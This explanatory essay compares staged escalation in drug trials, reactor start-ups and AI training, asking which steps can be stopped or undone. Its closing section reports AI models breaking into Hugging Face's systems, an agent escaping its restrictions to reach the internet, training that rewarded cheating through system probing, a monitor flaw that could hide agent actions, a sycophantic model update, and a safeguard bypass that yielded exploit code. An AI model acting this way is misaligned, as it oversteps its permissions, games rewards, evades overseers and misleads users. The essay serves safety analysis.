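# Reversible and permanent steps in staged escalation: drug doses, reactor power and trained AI models

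## How drug trials, reactors and AI developers move up in steps

Staged escalation means introducing something hazardous in small steps, and observing the effects of each step before deciding whether to take the next. Doctors use it when they first give a new drug to people, and nuclear engineers use it to bring a new reactor up to full power. Companies that build advanced AI models have adopted a version of it, releasing more capable models to wider groups of people, with safety tests between steps.

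A step is one planned increase in a drug's dose, a reactor's power, an AI model's abilities or access to the model. If the signs after a step are bad, the people in charge can stay at the current level by refusing the next step. They can also stop the current exposure by ending the doses, shutting down the reactor or switching off the servers that run the model. They move up in steps because they usually don't know the threshold beyond which serious harm begins. If they knew it, they could go straight to a level safely below it.

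### Dosing people for the first time

A first-in-human trial begins with animal and laboratory data, which only roughly predict what a drug will do in a person. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) describes how the trial's sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, should proceed. For healthy volunteers, the sponsor normally picks a starting dose too low to produce the drug's intended effect. The calculation is often based on the exposure at which animals showed no adverse effect. Before anyone receives the drug, the sponsor also writes a protocol that sets the largest permitted increase between doses, a maximum exposure and the rules for stopping.

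Staff then treat volunteers in small groups called cohorts, each at a higher dose than the last. Within a cohort, one person normally receives the drug first, and the rest wait while staff observe and review the results. In a trial with a placebo, a second person can receive the placebo at the same time as the first person receives the drug. Staff treat the next cohort only after reviewing the previous one's blood levels, drug effects and adverse events. Because harm can appear late, the agency wants each decision to consider data from all earlier cohorts. It gives the example of a team that requires 48 hours of safety data before raising the dose, and then sees a significant event on day seven. A protocol may allow a longer review if something unexpected turns up, but a sponsor who wants a shorter one must always file a substantial amendment.

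Under the minimum stopping rules for healthy volunteers, a single serious reaction that the drug may have caused is enough to trigger a stop, as are severe but non-serious reactions in two people in the same cohort. ("Serious" refers to consequences, such as a hospital stay, and "severe" to intensity.) Once a dose has met a rule for stopping escalation, the team is not allowed to try that dose again.

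The method depends heavily on being able to stop, and some of the agency's advice reflects this. For drugs given into a vein, the agency suggests that a slow infusion may be better than a single quick injection, because staff can cut an infusion short. It also asks sponsors choosing the size of a dose increase to consider how reliably doctors can detect an adverse effect before it becomes serious or irreversible.

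Cancer trials run on the same pattern with a higher tolerance for harm. The participants are typically patients whose disease has progressed despite standard treatment, and the aim has traditionally been to find the highest dose they can bear. According to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), in *Key Considerations for Improving Dosage Optimization in Oncology*, most first-in-human cancer trials still use a protocol known as the 3+3 design. Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu (2009), in *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials*, describe how it works. The event that matters is a dose-limiting toxicity: a toxic effect, presumably due to the drug, that the investigators have defined beforehand as unacceptable because it is severe, irreversible or both. Three patients receive a dose, and then:

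- If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients receive the next higher dose.
- If one of them has one, three more patients receive the same dose. Escalation resumes only if all three of the newcomers escape it.
- If two or more patients at that dose have one, escalation ends, and the recommended dose for later trials is conventionally the level just below.

The percentage increases usually shrink as the dose rises. In the classic scheme, the first step raises the dose by 100 per cent, and the following ones by 67, 50, 40 and then 30 to 35 per cent. Five such steps take a starting dose of 100 milligrams to somewhat over 900, so a trial can test a wide range of doses while keeping the later steps, which are more likely to cross the threshold, proportionally small.

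The 3+3 design finds the limit by exceeding it, since escalation ends only after at least two people have suffered a toxicity that the investigators had defined as unacceptable. The design is also fairly imprecise. If a dose would cause a dose-limiting toxicity in one patient out of three, the chance that none of the first three patients is affected is 8/27, or about 30 per cent. The chance that exactly one is affected and none of the next three is 12/27 × 8/27, or about 13 per cent. The trial therefore has about a 43 per cent chance of moving up from a dose that already harms a third of those who take it. Statisticians have developed designs that use the data from all dose levels, and Le Tourneau and colleagues note that most of these place extra limits on dose increases to avoid overshooting the threshold. But the 3+3 design has remained in use for decades, and its errors are surely tolerable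 partly because they reach only three to six patients at a time, whose doctors can stop giving them the drug.

Le Tourneau and colleagues judge that phase I trials in general capture chronic, delayed and cumulative effects poorly, because investigators typically count only the toxicities of the first treatment cycle and most patients with advanced cancer do not stay in a trial for long.

### Bringing a reactor to full power

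In a nuclear reactor, splitting atoms release neutrons, and those neutrons split more atoms. The reactor is critical when this chain reaction sustains itself. In *Vogtle Unit 3 reaches initial criticality* (2023), Georgia Power described reaching this point as the first safe start of the nuclear reaction inside its new reactor. Criticality is the normal condition of a working reactor, although the word suggests an emergency to outsiders. A reactor can be critical while producing almost no power.

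Operators control the chain reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. In pressurised-water reactors, the type discussed here, they also use boron dissolved in the cooling water. They start the reactor by withdrawing rods or diluting the boron. They can shut it down quickly with a scram, which releases the rods so that they drop into the core and end the chain reaction.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), describes an order of work that it considers acceptable for a new plant. With the fuel loaded and the reactor still subcritical, the operator first tests the shutdown equipment by timing the fall of the control rods, retesting any that are unusually slow or fast, and checking that both the automatic protection system and the manual scram work. The operator approaches criticality only when those systems are ready. By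 then, staff have predicted the rod positions and boron concentration at which the reactor should become critical, and have decided what to do if the plant departs from the prediction. They should also avoid passing through criticality with a period (the time in which power grows by a factor of roughly 2.7) shorter than about 30 seconds. At that limit, power rises tenfold in a little over a minute.

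Low-power tests follow, normally below 5 per cent of full power. The operator measures, among other things, how strongly the control rods suppress the reaction, and confirms by analysis that the reactor would still shut down with the single most effective rod stuck outside the core. The operator then raises power through a series of plateaus, a stage called power ascension. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants hold points at least at about 25, 50 and 75 per cent. At each one, people designated by the operator must evaluate and approve the test results before power goes any higher. Commission inspectors check that the operator has extrapolated from the results so far, compared the extrapolation with the plant's predicted behaviour, and found it, in the commission's words, "reasonable and prudent" to go on to the next plateau.

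Faults found early in this climb are easier to reach and repair, because a reactor builds up radioactive fission products as it runs. The commission also wants the tests ordered so that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment.

Vogtle Unit 3, in the US state of Georgia, went through the sequence in 2023. Georgia Power, in its *Twenty-ninth Semi-annual Vogtle Construction Monitoring Report* (2023), gives the dates:

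| Milestone | Date in 2023 |
|---|---|
| First criticality | 6 March |
| First connection to the grid | 1 April |
| 100 per cent power | 29 May |
| Commercial operation | 31 July |

The operator tested the unit at 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent of reactor power. The unit took twelve weeks to go from first criticality to full power and nine more to enter commercial service. Georgia Power reports that start-up testing revealed several problems, including some on the steam and turbine side of the plant, which was the first of its kind, and that solving them delayed completion. The project team then worked to resolve the same issues at the sister reactor, Unit 4, before its start-up.

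Vogtle 3 is an AP1000, a standard Westinghouse design. The generic specification for that design, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reproduced in *Changes related to Section 3.1.4, Rod Group Alignment Limits* (2014), requires each rod to fall from its fully withdrawn position in less than 2.47 seconds. That time runs from when the voltage begins to drop in the coils that hold the rod up until the rod enters the dashpot, a section that slows it near the end of its travel. It leaves out the time instruments need to detect a problem and the last part of the fall. Even allowing for these, an operator who scrams the reactor can end the chain reaction within seconds at any plateau, although the core goes on producing some heat afterwards.

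### Training a model and widening access

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called weights, which are more or less random when training starts. In the first phase, a training program runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Later rounds of training, on examples of good answers and on tasks that people or programs can score, turn the text predictor into an assistant or an agent that can operate a computer. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at various points during training.

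Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has that file and suitable software and chips can run the model. To serve the public, a company loads copies of the weights onto many servers. When a user sends a request, the chips do a long series of calculations with the weights to produce text or a command to another program. This usually doesn't change the weights. Switching off the servers ends the public's exposure to the model, much as a scram ends a chain reaction, but the file stays on the disk unchanged.

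A developer can therefore take a step by training a more capable model or by opening an existing one to more people. Access tends to start with the company's own staff, sometimes before training has finished. It then widens to selected outside testers or customers, often under restrictions, and later to the general public, through an app or an interface that lets other companies' software send requests. Up to this point the developer keeps the weights and sells only their use. Some developers then publish the weights, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Many models never reach that last level, and a developer that favours open release may go to it almost directly.

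Several leading AI developers have written safety frameworks for deciding when to move up a step. These usually center on conditional commitments. The developer lists abilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands or out of control, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon or skill at breaking into computer networks. For each ability, it describes a level that would call for stronger protection. It then tests its models at intervals during development and before release, using sets of questions, simulated tasks and attempts by experts to get around the safeguards. If a model reaches the level, or the developer cannot rule out that it has, the developer is supposed to delay the next step until certain protections are in place, such as better security around the weights or filters that block dangerous requests. How firmly a framework binds the developer varies between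 companies and between editions of the same framework.

This resembles a hold point, which is presumably part of its appeal, but it is looser in a few respects. The tests measure what a model could do, mostly under artificial conditions, whereas a dose-escalation trial records what the drug did to the people who took it. Reactor power has a unit and a design maximum, so "25 per cent" has a definite meaning before anyone reaches it. There is no comparable scale for an AI model's capability, and no rated maximum at which escalation ends. The developer also largely writes its own test plan and decides for itself what the results permit. Reactor operators approve their own results too, but a regulator has reviewed their plans and its inspectors monitor their work.

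Better tests and stricter outside review could narrow those gaps, but AI training would still differ from drug trials and reactor start-ups in what each step leaves behind. A cancer trial can find the dose limit by exceeding it, at the risk of harming a handful of patients, because the doctors can then stop dosing. A reactor operator can move to 50 per cent power without being certain of the result because the control rods can enter the core within seconds. Training an AI model produces a file that costs very little to copy, and copies can keep running after the developer has switched off its own servers. If drug trials and reactor start-ups are reasonable risks largely because someone can stop them, the case for going up in steps may be weaker for AI models, since they can outlast the developer's decision to stop.

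## What it means to undo a step, tested on a stopped dose and a scrammed reactor

Doctors can stop a course of drugs and operators can scram a reactor, but neither action puts everything back as it was. Some of the drug stays in the patient's body for a time, and the reactor core stays hot and radioactive. Whether these steps can be undone therefore depends on what counts as undoing them.

### Two conditions and four powers

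Bergen's (2017) dissertation in the ethics of technology, *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, sets two conditions for calling a technology reversible. A society must be able to stop developing and deploying it, and to undo the undesirable outcomes of what it has already built. Bergen arrived at the second condition partly by studying the United States, where orders for new nuclear plants dried up in the 1970s as safety rules tightened, costs rose and opponents gained more access to the courts. But the existing plants kept producing electricity and radioactive waste, and nobody had an adequate way to dispose of the waste.

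The American example also suggests that each condition runs together abilities that can come apart. Power companies gave up ordering reactors without switching off the ones they had. A country could switch off every reactor and still have the waste, or cart the waste away from a site and leave the ground contaminated. It helps to separate four powers:

- To refuse is to decline the next step.
- To stop is to end the present exposure.
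- To withdraw is to get back every instance of what the step introduced, such as the drug in a volunteer's blood or the radioactive material in a core.
- To repair is to restore what the step changed or damaged, such as an injured kidney or a contaminated building.

Bergen divides the undoing of consequences differently, into four ranked strategies. The best is remediation, which means removing the source of the problem and letting the surroundings recover on their own. Next is reconstruction, in which people remove the source and then rebuild what it spoiled. Containment leaves the source in place and shields people from it, as with the burial of nuclear waste. Compensation also leaves it in place, but pays the victims. In terms of the four powers, remediation and reconstruction both require withdrawal, and they differ in how much of the repair people have to do. Containment and compensation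 are the options left when nobody can withdraw the source, and Bergen is wary of counting compensation as a gain in reversibility.

The power to stop a programme can exist formally and still be hard to use. According to Bergen, a small group of officials in India held most of the authority over nuclear energy and kept much of the information secret, so opponents had little chance of halting the programme even where they had grounds to. In France, the state electricity company replaced one type of reactor with another while the overall programme continued, which Bergen calls a partial reversal. He concludes that reversibility is a matter of degree and that the same machine may be easier to give up in one country than in another.

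### Getting back to the starting point

Researchers in machine learning have a more exact version of this idea, because they train robots by trial and error and robots break. They often model the robot's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, the probabilities of the possible next states. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out that most exploration algorithms assume the robot can get from any state to any other. Physical systems rarely allow this, since a crashed robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover on its own.

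Moldovan and Abbeel replace the assumption with a requirement. The robot starts from a home state, written s₀, such as standing on the ground. At some time T the experimenter recalls it, perhaps because fuel is running low. By then the robot is in some state S_T. Its exploration policy counts as safe at level δ if there is a return policy π_r for which

Pr(π_r leads from S_T back to s₀) ≥ δ.

The probability covers both luck and the experimenter's uncertainty about how the robot's surroundings work. With δ at 0.99, the experimenter must expect at least a 99 per cent chance of getting the helicopter down safely when the recall comes. That figure has to hold for the whole outing. If each of fifty moves in a row carried an independent 1 per cent chance of no return, the helicopter would get home only about 60 per cent of the time.

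Their paper opens with a novice pilot who spins up the blades of a model helicopter until it barely lifts off, then puts it straight back down. While learning the controls, the novice stays low enough that the helicopter would still land safely if shut down. Higher up, shutting it down would cause a crash, so the pilot would need to make a controlled descent, which the novice may not yet have learned to do.

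Moldovan and Abbeel show that a robot cannot always stay safe by sorting states into safe and unsafe ones and keeping to the safe ones, because safety can depend on how often it visits a state. In one of their examples, the same action from the same state is part of both a policy that is safe at a level of 0.8 and a policy that is certain to end in a trap. Similarly, a tablet that does no harm when taken once may do a lot of harm when taken every day for a year.

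Moldovan and Abbeel also require a single return policy that works well enough across everything the experimenter considers possible. They count a step as unsafe if the experimenter is certain that a way back exists but doesn't know which of two routes it is. A doctor is in this position if some antidote must work but nobody knows which one. Averaging over the possibilities can also mislead. If a remedy either always works or never works, with equal chances, there is a 50 per cent chance that ten attempts all fail. Treating each attempt as having an independent 50 per cent chance of success would make at least one success look almost certain.

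Checking the requirement exactly is NP-hard, so in practice computers can't do it for large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check, even though it also rules out some safe exploration. In their simulations, which included a Martian landscape, the method explored better than classical methods, presumably because a robot that gets stuck early learns little afterwards.

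Later work comes closer to labelling individual states. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm that starts from a few states and actions already known to be safe. Assuming that safety varies regularly between neighbouring states, the algorithm works out which nearby states are safe to try, and with high probability it explores everything it can safely reach without getting stuck. A drug trial moves from one dose to the next in much the same way, on the similar assumption that the next dose will resemble the last.

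For practical purposes this mathematics leaves out two things. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition counts a return as a return however long it takes, provided the time is finite, and it sets no limit on what the return costs. A reactor site that became harmless after ten thousand years would qualify. Adding a deadline and a budget gives a more useful test. A step is recoverable if, with high enough probability,

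time to notice + time to stop + time to withdraw < time until serious harm,

and if the cost of stopping and withdrawing is bearable. A step is permanent if nobody can withdraw its product at all, even if no further step follows.

Steps tend to become harder to undo the longer people wait. In a separate article, Bergen draws on economic theories of how societies become locked in to a technology. People build test sites, write regulations and settle on methods for judging risk, and each of these commitments takes effort to undo. Where the commitments depend on one another, undoing one means undoing several, so a decision that was easy to reverse in its first year may be ruinous to reverse in its twentieth. Keeping a step reversible also takes resources from the start. Hospitals have to keep staff at the bedside, and reactor operators have to maintain pumps that they hope never to need. Bergen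 suspects that there is a limit to how reversible a technology can be, because it is useful partly through becoming a fixed part of people's lives, and one that remained completely reversible might never get established.

### A stopped dose

When doctors stop giving a drug, the patient's body does the withdrawing, mainly through the liver and kidneys. Many drugs disappear at a rate proportional to the amount present, so each has a half-life, h, in which half of what is left goes. After a time t the fraction remaining is

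2^(−t/h).

After five half-lives, 1/32 of the drug remains, or about 3 per cent. That takes two and a half days for a drug with a half-life of 12 hours, and 250 days for one with a half-life of 50 days. Doctors can speed up clearance of some drugs with an antidote or dialysis, but for many they can only wait. A few gene therapies have no half-life in this sense, because the altered cells persist.

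The same formula shows how long an overshoot lasts. Suppose a dose raises the blood level to 25 per cent above the threshold for harm. The level takes about a third of a half-life to fall back below the threshold, or roughly four hours for the 12-hour drug and sixteen days for the 50-day drug. A doctor might well accept four hours of mild toxicity, but sixteen days of it could do lasting damage, even though the doctor stopped the drug just as promptly.

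Repeated doses widen the gap between the two drugs. Someone who takes the 12-hour drug once a day never has much more than 1.3 doses in the body. With the 50-day drug, daily doses accumulate until the body holds about 73 of them. If the patient then stops, the amount takes around ten months to fall to one dose. These figures assume that the patient absorbs every dose fully and clears the drug at a steady rate. The patient can refuse the next tablet of either drug just as easily, but the 50-day drug takes a hundred times longer to clear. A trial that raised doses every week would therefore be much riskier with that drug, because each decision would be based on effects seen while the drug level was still rising.

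Clearing a drug from the body does not help if the harm comes first. In March 2006, at a research unit in London's Northwick Park Hospital, six healthy men became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody designed to activate certain immune cells. Each man had a single infusion lasting a few minutes, and staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that monkeys had tolerated. Within about an hour and a half, the men's immune systems were releasing massive amounts of inflammatory signals, a reaction called a cytokine storm. All six were critically ill with organ failure within a day. They survived with intensive care, but one lost toes and parts of several fingers.

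The staff could refuse to give a higher dose, and they did. They had no infusion left to stop, because the infusions were over in minutes and the symptoms took about an hour to appear. Removing the antibody would probably have done little by then, since the drug had set off a reaction that the men's own cells were carrying on. The staff could only repair the damage, and the repair was incomplete. By the test for a recoverable step, the time to notice was already too long, because the first sign of danger was the start of the harm.

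If the staff had given one man the drug and waited several hours before the next infusion, probably only he would have fallen ill. That is a good argument for dosing a single volunteer first, as European regulators now expect. Doing so reduces the number of people who might need the drug's effects reversed, and a trial can do it even when it has no power to stop or withdraw the drug. It doesn't make the effects any easier to reverse in the first volunteer.

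### A scrammed reactor

A scram stops a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, and the TGN1412 trial had no equivalent. The fuel still produces heat after a scram, because splitting atoms leaves radioactive fragments that release heat as they decay. The control rods have no effect on this decay heat.

Engineers estimate it with a simple approximation, which holds from about ten seconds to a hundred days after shutdown:

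P = 0.066 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's power before the scram, T is how long the reactor had been running and t is the time since the scram, with both times in seconds. The formula is usually named after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner. Argonne National Laboratory checked the papers by Way and Wigner that seemed to be its source but could not find it there. The laboratory also noted that the versions in circulation differ only in the constant. The results below are therefore approximate. They are for a large reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, after a year at full power.

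| Time since scram | Decay heat (megawatts) | Share of full power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 81 | 2.7 per cent |
| 1 hour | 32 | 1.1 per cent |
| 1 day | 14 | 0.5 per cent |
| 1 week | 8 | 0.25 per cent |

The heat drops by more than half between the first minute and the end of the first hour, but later takes from the end of the first day to the end of the first week to halve. It has no single half-life because the core contains many radioactive substances, and the short-lived ones decay first. One per cent of full power is 32 megawatts, enough to boil away about 14 litres of water every second. If nobody removes the heat, the core gets hotter until the fuel melts, according to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*. Like the helicopter at height, a scrammed reactor still has to be brought to a safe state, which takes pumps, water and usually electricity for weeks or longer.

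In March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania scrammed within seconds of a fault in the non-nuclear part of the plant. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted. Bergen describes the effects on people's health as minimal, but the reactor never ran again.

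In March 2011, the three operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan scrammed automatically when an earthquake struck. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and cut off almost all the electricity the cooling systems needed. Decay heat had by then fallen to around 1 per cent of full power, but all three cores melted over the following days and released radioactive material over a wide area.

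In both accidents the scram worked as the designers intended, but the cores melted because the operators lost the means of removing the remaining heat. A faster scram would have made almost no difference. Inserting the control rods also cannot recover fuel that has already melted and leaked.

The formula also gives a reason for testing at low power first. Decay heat rises with both the power level and the time spent there. If the same reactor had run for one day at 5 per cent of full power, then an hour after a scram it would give off about 0.9 megawatts instead of 32. After a week it would give off about 18 kilowatts, less than many household boilers produce. At that level a scram is almost enough by itself to make the reactor safe. At each higher plateau a scram works just as fast, but the operator depends more on the cooling that has to follow.

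### The plant that ran for a few months

Even low-power operation leaves a reactor radioactive. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, never produced electricity commercially, but its owner still had to dispose of a radioactive reactor.

By 1984 the Long Island Lighting Company had finished building the plant, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was satisfied with its technical safety. But after Three Mile Island the law also required an emergency plan for the surrounding area. New York State and Suffolk County, where the plant stood, refused to take part in one because they believed such a crowded area could not be evacuated effectively. They also argued that testing the plant would contaminate the reactor needlessly, since it would probably never get a full-power licence.

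The Nuclear Regulatory Commission went ahead in four phases: the company was to load the fuel, bring the reactor to criticality cold, heat it up at about 1 per cent of its rated power, and run it at between 1 and 5 per cent. Permission for the first two phases came in November 1984 and for the others in June 1985. Mr Edles, a member of the commission's appeal board, dissented. He thought the decision allowing the later phases probably contained errors, and he wanted to delay those phases, "with the attendant contamination of the plant", until the errors were corrected.

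The state and county asked a federal appeals court to halt the tests, and in July 1985 it declined. According to the text of *Cuomo v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1985) in the Environmental Law Reporter, the judges accepted that low-power testing was "an irreversible change from the status quo" but denied that it was irreparable harm, which required an injury "both certain and great". Radiation could harm workers or escape into the surroundings, and money would not repair that, but the judges found these outcomes too unlikely to count.

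The commission argued, with some force, that a full-power licence is never certain when low-power testing begins, so a rule against testing under uncertainty might delay every plant. Waiting could also forfeit one of the main benefits of testing, finding faults early. But the company did not expect low-power tests to reveal any major problem and could not say how much early testing would help. If the plant never opened, any faults the tests found would hardly matter.

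Testing began on 7 July 1985 and continued until October, with another round in August 1986. The state and county had warned that their case would become pointless once the reactor was radioactive, because no court could then give them anything useful. In March 1987 a different panel of judges did dismiss the case as moot, since the company had already irradiated the core and the coolant. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Cuomo v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) records that both sides conceded that further tests would add environmental effects ranging from "minor" to "virtually zero". The court therefore never decided whether the commission should have studied the matter further before allowing the tests.

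The company received Shoreham's full-power licence in April 1989, after it had agreed with the state to give the plant up. A local school district and others who wanted the plant to run complained that the company was dismantling it piecemeal, which would rule out full-power operation before an environmental review was complete. The court dismissed one such case in January 1990 because, as quoted in a Nuclear Regulatory Commission brief, the opponents of closure had not shown any "imminent irreparable injury". *Bid to Delay Dismantling of A-Plant Fails*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that in July 1991 the court also refused a request from the Bush administration and others to block a licence that only let the company possess the plant. The plant's opponents, and later its supporters, had asked judges to stop something that would be hard to reverse, and both failed to show that the loss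 was serious enough.

Dismantling started in June 1992. The Los Angeles Times (1992) put the planned cost of removing the radioactive waste and taking the plant apart at 186 million dollars. Some of that money would have gone on demolition even if the reactor had never run, but the figure gives an idea of what a few months of tests at no more than 5 per cent power could commit an owner to. Shoreham was the first large commercial nuclear plant in the United States to be decommissioned, and *Shoreham decommissioning*, a summary of the project, notes that changes in the availability of burial space for radioactive waste strongly affected the work.

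The work was over by August 1994. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (1995) reports that the owner sent the slightly irradiated fuel to the Limerick nuclear plant for use there and removed all the contaminated waste from the site. An independent contractor confirmed the radiation measurements, and the commission's staff found the site fit for unrestricted use. However, the commission had raised the usual limit on average surface contamination for two radioactive substances, iron-55 and tritium, from 5,000 to 200,000 disintegrations per minute per 100 square centimetres. This allowed the owner to leave major parts of the concrete shield around the reactor in place.

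Shoreham was recoverable, in that the owner stopped the reactor and removed the fuel and contaminated waste before anything serious happened. The removal took years and a great deal of money, and it required another reactor operator willing to take the fuel and a place to bury the waste.

### If nothing is strictly reversible

If undoing a step means restoring everything to how it was, no step can be undone. By that standard nobody undid Shoreham, because some radioactivity stayed in the concrete, the waste went elsewhere, and the years and the money were gone. Even a volunteer who has cleared the last of a drug is a few days older and may have acquired antibodies to it. Bergen accepts that nobody can go back in time and start over, and he ranks his four strategies by how close each comes to that unattainable ideal. The strict standard would put a stopped aspirin in the same class as a core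 meltdown, which would make the idea of reversibility useless to people deciding on the next step.

They care whether the remaining differences are tolerable and whether they are shrinking. The judges in the Shoreham case made a similar distinction between irreversible change and irreparable harm. The distinction is sensible, but somebody has to decide which changes count as harm, and that judgment can be self-serving or mistaken. At Shoreham, the regulator that had permitted the tests also decided how much contamination the owner could leave behind. The higher limits may well have been safe, but it is easier to declare a full recovery when you can choose the standard for one.

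A scram stops a reactor's chain reaction about as well as any technology can stop a process. It does little to withdraw what the step introduced, since the radioactive material stays in the core, and it repairs no damage. Stopping a drug in a trial has similar limits, except that the body usually removes the drug without help. Staged escalation has still worked in both fields, partly because the early steps leave little behind and partly because what they leave behind fades.

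AI developers differ from doctors and reactor operators only in degree in their power to refuse, stop and repair. A developer can refuse to train a larger model just as an operator can refuse to leave a plateau, although competitors may make refusal harder, and can stop by switching off its servers. Repair is uncertain in all three fields because some injuries heal and some do not. The fourth power, withdrawal, differs in kind once a copy of a model's weights has left the developer's control. When a patient has cleared 97 per cent of a drug, the remaining 3 per cent usually has little effect and continues to disappear. If a developer somehow deleted 97 per cent of the copies of a model, each remaining copy would be as capable as the original, and anyone who held one could make as many more as they liked.

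## What a developer can undo while it holds every copy

If no copy of a model's weights has left the developer's computers, switching off the servers stops the model everywhere at once and, unlike a reactor scram, leaves no decay heat. The developer still has the file, so it can restart the model later, go back to an earlier version or erase the weights.

A developer that holds every copy of a model can stop and withdraw it very quickly. Whether the developer can undo a step therefore depends mostly on how soon staff notice a problem and decide to act.

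### Pausing a training run

Engineers pause training by saving a checkpoint and the records the training program needs to continue, then freeing the chips for other work. The model's weights keep everything it has learned so far.

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. The first pause followed a break-in in July by models it was testing, which got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behaviour that earned a good score. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring. It expected the extended monitoring to add roughly 20 per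 cent to the computing cost of the work being monitored. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The company mentioned "great cost" but gave no figure. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between 4 and 15 million dollars.

The second pause began with a smaller event on 20 September, when an agent doing a training exercise in search found a gap in its restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. It had no permission to use the live internet. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run then failed to stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether they ought to stop it. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the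 review began.

A reactor's protection system drops the control rods automatically. OpenAI's engineers could have ended the run just as abruptly, but the automatic stop failed and the staff meant to back it up hesitated. Little harm seems to have followed this time. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

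OpenAI decided never to resume training that model, even though the training program had been penalising the behaviour correctly. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company also paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found several ways out, including some through previously unknown software flaws, and the company made repairs before restarting.

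OpenAI itself judged that the repairs were good enough. On 22 October two organisations that assess risks from AI, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI also expects to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

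### Returning to a checkpoint

A doctor can wait for a drug to clear but cannot return a patient to exactly the state they were in a month ago. Engineers can do this with a model by loading an old checkpoint, which restores every parameter to the value it had when they saved it.

A developer that returns to an earlier checkpoint loses all the training done since, good and bad. Suppose a fault enters on day 20 and the engineers notice it on day 50. They have to find the last good checkpoint and discard 30 days of work. If they have 64 checkpoints, they can find the last good one in six tests by testing one in the middle, then one in the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This assumes that the fault persists once it enters and that the test always detects it. If the fault appears in only one conversation in ten thousand, testers may well approve a checkpoint that already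 has it.

A fault can also build up gradually. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to cheat by probing the computer systems around a task became more frequent during a training run behind the model mainly responsible for the July incident. Training had rewarded some of these attempts because they produced the right answer. The model probably didn't go wrong on any single day, so anyone picking a checkpoint to return to would have had to decide how much cheating to accept.

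### Taking a model away from its users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and restored the earlier version. The update, released on the 24th and 25th, flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that it had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. On the night of Sunday the 27th, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

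The update was therefore in use for four or five days, and OpenAI spent more of that time discovering the fault than removing it. The company could easily restore the old version because it still had the file, but it had no similarly easy way to find out what the flattery had led people to do over the weekend.

Anthropic withdrew a model for longer in June 2026, on the orders of the US government. It had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the government directed it to deny foreign nationals all access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government gave the order because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their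 method led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

On 26 June the government agreed that a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day, after about 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

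Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. These were the company's own tests of its own product, but if they are right, the suspension prevented very little harm. The suspension does show that a developer can withdraw a very widely used model within hours and restore it intact. It also removed the model for everyone, although the order was about some users.

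In that case, Anthropic could also search earlier conversations for misuse, because it already required customer data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo past misuse, but such records may help a developer warn the victims.

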